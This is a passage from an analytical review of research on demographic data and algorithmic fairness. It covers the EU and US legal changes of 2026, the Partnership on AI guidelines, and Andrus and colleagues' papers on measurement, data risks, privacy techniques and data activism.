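The European Union justifies the permission by calling bias detection a substantial public interest, much as supporters of wider collection do. Cautious legal teams now have a much clearer answer on whether testing is allowed, but they can still decline to test because the wider permission creates no duty to do so. Developers of high-risk systems will have such a duty. Its new start dates are December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

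The conditions also do not solve some of the interviewees' problems. The ban on access by other parties appears to keep the data from many of the outside auditors who already struggled to get it. None of the six conditions requires the organisation to obtain consent or to involve the people concerned in deciding how to use the data, which Andrus and colleagues had wanted, although the GDPR's other protections still apply.

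Critics think the safeguards are too weak. The European Commission had proposed that processing need only be "necessary". Cuatrecasas credit the Council and Parliament with restoring the stricter wording. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had also recommended this in a January 2026 opinion. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still lists special category data among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates protection.

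### US law since the interviews

The US federal government has removed one of the main reasons for lenders to test for bias. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a policy that looks neutral but harms one group much more than others, even if nobody intended it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a final rule published in April 2026, withdraws this doctrine from the main federal law against discrimination in credit. The rule carries out a mandate from President Trump, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* describes it as the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency has taken this position. The agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most opposed it.

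The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. It reduces the liability that made lenders afraid of finding disparities, but also their incentive to look for them. BISG loses much of its purpose for these loans if regulators no longer act on unintended disparities, although it could still help reveal deliberate discrimination. Home loans are a partial exception because the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the separate Fair Housing Act, as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) points out.

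A federal court may set the rule aside, as the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) requests. The other plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) reports that the private plaintiffs' business includes detecting and reducing bias in credit models. Their involvement suggests that they expect lenders to want less testing. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects written arguments to continue into January 2027.

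The government has also delayed a Biden-era rule that would have required lenders to collect demographic data on small-business borrowers. Community groups sued in July 2025 over the CFPB's decision to stop implementing it, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Trump CFPB's Move to Halt Small Business Data Rule Draws Lawsuit* (2025). The CFPB has since revised which lenders, loans and data the rule covers, and lenders do not have to comply until January 2028.

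### The Partnership's guidelines

The Partnership on AI continued to work on demographic data after Andrus left. From January 2023 to March 2024, it held monthly meetings of a working group that included people from Apple, DeepMind and the Center for Democracy and Technology. *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* (McCullough and Villeneuve, 2025) sets out the resulting advice, which the Partnership had introduced in May 2024 and promoted again in January 2025.

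The guidelines cover each stage from planning to deletion, and ask organisations to let people describe their own identities, work out with communities what counts as fair, seek consent throughout and analyse results with equity in mind. Unlike self-identification, BISG gives the applicant no say in the result. McCullough and Villeneuve acknowledge that inference can pose fewer privacy risks and produce larger datasets, while self-identification takes more time and money. The interviews suggest that this trade-off is hard, since very few people answered the banks' optional surveys.

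One of the 2021 participants doubted that any company would ask millions of existing users for their gender identity. Apple later did something similar on a smaller scale. According to the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, people in some US states who added an identity card to their iPhone could choose to share demographic data so that Apple and the state could check the process for bias. Apple kept the data for 90 days.

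The guidelines are voluntary, and McCullough and Villeneuve expect large organisations to find them easier to follow than smaller ones. They wrote the guidelines for systems that perform a fixed task, such as screening CVs, and left for later work models that continue to adapt after release.

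## Arguments and case studies on the harms of measuring people

The interviews were mostly about data that companies lacked. Three other papers by Andrus are about the harms that result when institutions have data on people and act on it. In 2019 the proposed remedy was for institutions to repair their own measures, in 2022 it was for people to control the data about them, and in 2025 it was for activists to rely more on other kinds of knowledge.

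### Using machine learning to check measures

In *Towards a Just Theory of Measurement*, Andrus and Gilbert (2019) propose that institutions use machine learning to find faults in their own measures, instead of building a definition of fairness into a model. They use the term "construct" for the unobserved quality behind a measure, such as poverty. An agency can record a family's funds, daily calories and risk of illness, but these are only proxies for poverty.

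Andrus and Gilbert start from a scheme by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, in which an institution moves from observations to constructs to decisions. For example, an admissions officer sees grades, takes them as a sign of intelligence, and admits or rejects the applicant. Andrus and Gilbert add that decisions also change later observations. People who get short-term housing from a welfare programme have less contact with shelters and the police, so they look different in the programme's records, even though they may soon be homeless again.

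Engineers run "measurement assurance programs" to check that their sensors measure the right thing and work properly. Social measures are harder to check because people react to them. Under Campbell's law, the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Andrus and Gilbert's version for social measures has four checks:

1. Do the measures match the construct? A college might analyse its past admissions and find that exam scores counted the same whatever school the applicant came from. A bare pass may show great drive in a student from an underserved school, so the college could weight scores by school.
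2. Do staff collect the measures consistently? Some caseworkers win more trust than others and so learn more, and income figures usually leave out illegal earnings.
3. Do decisions have the intended effect? The institution can compare models from different periods. If a measure stops predicting outcomes, people may have learned to game it, or the population may have changed.
4. Does the construct itself hold up? The institution should record which results would prove it wrong. Predictions that stay the same whatever the institution does are a reason to question it.

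The machine learning only raises questions. Staff have to answer them, with help from ethnographers, survey specialists and the people affected.

### A child-welfare tool in Allegheny County

The paper's main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania used to estimate risk to children. Andrus and Gilbert rely on a case study by Virginia Eubanks and describe the tool as it was when she studied it. Abuse and neglect are hard to confirm unless a child dies or nearly dies, so the tool predicted two substitutes: whether someone would report the family again, and whether the agency would remove the child. Its developers took 287 variables from the agency's database and kept 156 because they correlated with these outcomes.

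Suppose that 50 of 1,000 poor families and 50 of 1,000 richer ones neglect a child, but outsiders report 40 of the poor families and 10 of the richer ones. A model that predicted reports perfectly would rate the poor families as four times as risky, and testing it against reports would reveal no error.

To decide what would be fair as well as accurate, Andrus and Gilbert draw on the philosopher John Rawls. He asked what principles people would choose for a society if they did not know how rich, powerful or able they would be in it. He thought they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the most extensive basic liberties compatible with the same liberties for all. The second allows inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to everyone on fair terms and benefit the worst-off. Rawls called the requirement to benefit the worst-off the difference principle.

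Andrus and Gilbert apply these principles through the four checks. Under the first check, caseworkers might find that the tool uses zip codes, which are not evidence of how a particular parent behaves. They should then press to have them removed, because judging parents by zip code may violate the liberty principle. The second check applies the difference principle. Welfare staff often have a legal duty to report suspected abuse, while private therapists often do not, so poor families come under more scrutiny. The agency should therefore audit selected referrals instead of processing them all the same way.

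Under the third check, the agency must account for the effects of its own help. Parents who accept support must attend time-consuming courses and let inspectors into their homes. They then have less time for their children, and the agency is more likely to notice. Andrus and Gilbert suggest using a separate method to predict risk for these families.

The fourth check is whether the agency treats poverty as neglect. It probably does if a family's poverty raises its score by more than poverty's effects on things like school attendance can explain. Andrus and Gilbert would separate intentional neglect from neglect caused by a lack of means, and respond to the second kind with support. This is their most useful suggestion, because it changes what the agency does for families as well as how it ranks them.

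The argument depends little on Rawls. Anyone who thinks it wrong to punish poverty would draw the same distinction, and the paper acknowledges that other theories of fairness could replace his. One of its proposed replacements for zip codes, the local "concentration of cultural groups that condone abuse", seems worse than zip codes because it would judge families by their neighbours' culture. The programme was also not tested in Allegheny County. It depends on an institution that wants to find its own faults, and many companies in the later interviews were afraid to look for theirs.

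### Six risks of collecting demographic data

In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Andrus and Villeneuve are less willing to trust the institution doing the measuring. They describe three risks to individuals and three to communities when organisations collect demographic data.

The individual risk people discuss most is loss of privacy. US authorities can detain and deport people because of their immigration status, and data on birthplace, language or contacts can help them infer that status even if nobody recorded it. Another risk is miscategorisation. A person may choose one racial category on a form while most strangers see them as another, so a test based on the form can miss discrimination based on appearance. Organisations may also use data in ways people never agreed to. The US government developed a tool called PATTERN in 2019 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending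 and guide their rehabilitation, but in March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to decide who could move to home confinement during the pandemic.

One danger for communities is surveillance, which can make a whole group withdraw. Users of the gay dating app Grindr became much less willing to share their HIV status there after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms. Measurement can also misrepresent communities. BISG, the method lenders used to estimate race from surname and address, puts Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in one category, so it cannot reveal a disadvantage that affects only some of them. The last risk is that private companies will decide what counts as bias. Insurers justified charging some demographic groups more by arguing that each customer should pay for their own risk, which they called "actuarial fairness".

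Like the interviews, these cases show that a harm is real and how it happens, but not how often it happens or how likely a company is to cause it by collecting data only to test for bias. Of the four named examples, only BISG was used by organisations for such tests. PATTERN is still a fair warning, because any stored data can be put to a new use. The insurance example is weaker, because insurers wanted the data for setting prices from the start.

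Andrus and Villeneuve agree with advocates of wider collection that discrimination can stay hidden without demographic data. They cite the early COVID-19 pandemic, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local records often omitted it. The greater vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino communities remained largely hidden until data collection and inference improved. Inference helped reveal the problem even though Andrus and Villeneuve consider it one of the riskiest methods for accuracy and privacy.

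But they argue that small studies and qualitative research can also reveal unequal treatment. That may work for a single company's product, but interviews could hardly have measured the unequal effects of a disease across a country. They say they do not oppose all data collection, and their argument is better read as a set of conditions for it. They are firmer about systems that do harm simply by being in use, where they think testing for bias would distract from the question of whether to use the system at all.

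### Encryption, cooperatives and trusts

Some of the remedies they consider are technical. One is k-anonymity, which makes details such as age less precise until at least k people share every combination in the dataset. A related method, p-sensitivity, prevents someone who knows everything else about a person from working out the sensitive detail. Differential privacy limits how much any one person can affect the published result. If datasets D and D′ differ by one person, a method M must satisfy

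P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set of possible results S. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more random noise. For a simple count with ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. This hardly matters in a group of 20,000 applicants, but in a group of 20 it could hide a disparity or create a false one. The smallest minorities would get the least reliable tests.

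Secure multiparty computation lets an analyst calculate totals while individual answers stay encrypted. In a simple version, a person's answer of 1 might be split into 638, held by one organisation, and −637, held by another. Each organisation adds up the numbers it holds for everyone, and only the two sums together reveal how many people answered 1.

These techniques protect people's identities but do not give them control. Encryption does not correct a form that puts someone in the wrong category, or give that person more say in what the data is for. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore favour combining encryption with data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and govern it together, or data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages it for them. Members could choose the categories and help decide what a fairness test should measure. Some Indigenous tribes that collect their own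 data have already rejected "blood quantum", a standard imposed by outsiders that defines membership by ancestry.

Shared control of data does not protect people outside the group. US immigration authorities have bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants, and data from some members of a community can expose others in the same way. If a trust pays for data, poorer people may feel more pressure to give up their privacy.

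The largest obstacle is that companies have little reason to deal with a cooperative or trust unless they are forced to. Andrus and Villeneuve look to activists, academics and policymakers to press for stronger enforcement of anti-discrimination and privacy rules. They were encouraged that Meta and Airbnb had begun exploring whether third parties could hold data for fairness tests. In US lending, the 2026 change to credit rules has since weakened the outside pressure their proposal depends on.

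### When activists adopt data

Data cooperatives are still based on the assumption that people gain influence by turning their experience into data. Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta (2025) question this assumption in *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism*. They define data-centrism as treating quantified data as the most reliable way to know the world and decide what to do, to the exclusion of other ways of knowing. They do not regard every use of data as data-centric. They open with a public meeting Andrus attended in Seattle about a gunshot-detection system. Speakers warned against trusting such systems, but one later defended the campaigners' own plan by saying that "the data doesn't lie".

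Andrus and colleagues take the term "epistemological ambiguity" from Muravyov's research on Russian activists who mapped infrastructure problems. Those activists knew their data was partial and often came from unreliable local governments, but they had to treat it as good enough if they wanted to change anything. Andrus and colleagues ask how working this way affects the other kinds of knowledge that movements use, such as personal experience and storytelling.

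They chose three campaigns whose reliance on data ranged from heavy to minimal. They interviewed none of the activists, and for the first two campaigns they used published research and the activists' own materials. They acknowledge they probably missed most of the relevant decisions. The cases are again evidence of how a tension arises, but not of how common it is.

In Cape Town, the Social Justice Coalition audited sanitation in Khayelitsha, a township of mostly informal housing. Activists obtained the government's account of its services, and residents then collected their own data to compare with it. Talking to neighbours also helped residents see that they shared problems. City officials rejected the findings of the first two audits, so the organisers tried to make the third too rigorous to attack. They had three days to collect and analyse the data before a public meeting with elected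 officials. Participants offered political explanations for the failures, but the organisers largely set these aside because the available data could not easily support them. One organiser, Rossouw, later thought they had put too much emphasis on the data and too little on residents' experience. A guide by a network of nine nonprofits now warns of a "Data Trap", because no amount of evidence will satisfy officials determined to reject it.

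Testimony might not have persuaded Cape Town's officials either, and one participant in the audits valued being able to answer critics with scientific evidence. The clearest loss was inside the movement, where residents' explanations mattered less once the analysis began.

The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, founded in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013, found a better balance. Its first map covered evictions under the Ellis Act, a California law meant to let long-standing landlords leave the rental business. The project showed that speculators were buying buildings, evicting the tenants and selling the units as condominiums. Members came to feel that the map left out what eviction meant to people, so they began adding oral histories. They also built EvictorBook, which lets tenants look up the eviction history of their building and the network of companies behind their landlord. EvictorBook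 directly supports tenants' organising and could hardly exist without data.

### Seattle's homelessness dashboard

The authors did the third case study themselves, on Stop the Sweeps, a group that opposes Seattle's removal of tent and vehicle camps. None of them belonged to the group, but Andrus had attended several of its rallies and events. The authors sorted the group's Instagram, Facebook and Twitter posts from August 2023 to February 2024 by topic, searched local news coverage and used field notes. They then compared this material with the city's public dashboard on homelessness.

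The dashboard counts "shelter offers", "debris" and camp "closures". According to the group, many offers are for a place in a large shared room, some come only once a removal is under way, and some people get no offer at all. The debris includes tents, belongings and, in one photographed case, a disabled person's mobility aid. After a closure, most people have to camp somewhere else. A low acceptance rate may therefore reflect poor offers, although the dashboard makes it look as if homeless people are refusing help.

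Andrus and colleagues call this "generative epistemological refusal", meaning that activists reject the terms of the official data and offer a different account built on other kinds of knowledge. The label is an interpretation, because the researchers found no post in which the group explicitly disputed the dashboard. The researchers doubt that a rival count would add much, and fear it would take time from helping people during removals. But posts by a campaign group cannot show what share of offers were unsuitable, and a count might persuade residents who distrust the campaigners. The researchers also do not measure whether the posts changed public opinion or city policy.

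The dashboard listed the debris for one quarter of 2023 as "approximately 1,631,455 million pounds", presumably a mistake for 1.6 million pounds. Andrus and colleagues repeat the figure twice without comment.

From the three cases they build a model that compares data-centrism to a magnetic field. The more a campaign relies on data, the stronger the pull to ignore other knowledge, and the more deliberately the campaign has to resist. The model is a metaphor and makes no measurable predictions. They suggest that activists ask whether a project will entrench the role of data in an issue, what it will take attention from, and whether relying on community knowledge would work instead. They also want teaching about data to begin by building the confidence to reject official figures, before any technical training. They say the model's biggest open question is how activists can develop this capacity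 to refuse.

### Later evidence from Ireland

No later study appears to have applied the model or directly disputed it. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026), on missing and murdered Indigenous people, cites the article only in a list of works on extractive research. The most relevant evidence comes from three studies involving Ireland's Community Action Tenants Union, but these are not independent tests because their research teams overlap.

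*Organising collectives, collectivising data* (Mutter, Hynes and colleagues, 2026) describes how union members built a database of evictions. Members read 1,387 official dispute cases and identified 353 illegal evictions, and sharing the work helped to build solidarity. Finding legal evictions meant searching over 19,000 documents, which required automated extraction that few members could help with. Members also knocked on doors and heard about illegal rent increases and overcrowding, but they left these accounts out of the database and website. This resembles the loss in Cape Town, but the cause was different. Members valued the stories but worried about exposing vulnerable tenants, breaching privacy law and being sued for defamation, and rejecting data-centrism would not remove those concerns.

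Davret and colleagues compared the union with a network of planning experts in Dublin. In both organisations, data work was marginal and only a few people did it, which suggests that the pull of data is weaker in some movements than the magnetic model implies. They still found a tension between "data work" and "groundwork", because technical tasks risked giving experts higher status than other members.

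Borrowing the authority of research can also work. *From data collection to direct action*, by Tubridy, de Tymowski and Bresnihan, describes a project with the union on a Dublin public housing estate that led to material improvements for tenants. The researchers openly took the tenants' side while drawing on their academic authority. The Cape Town auditors had tried and failed to win that kind of authority through rigour alone.
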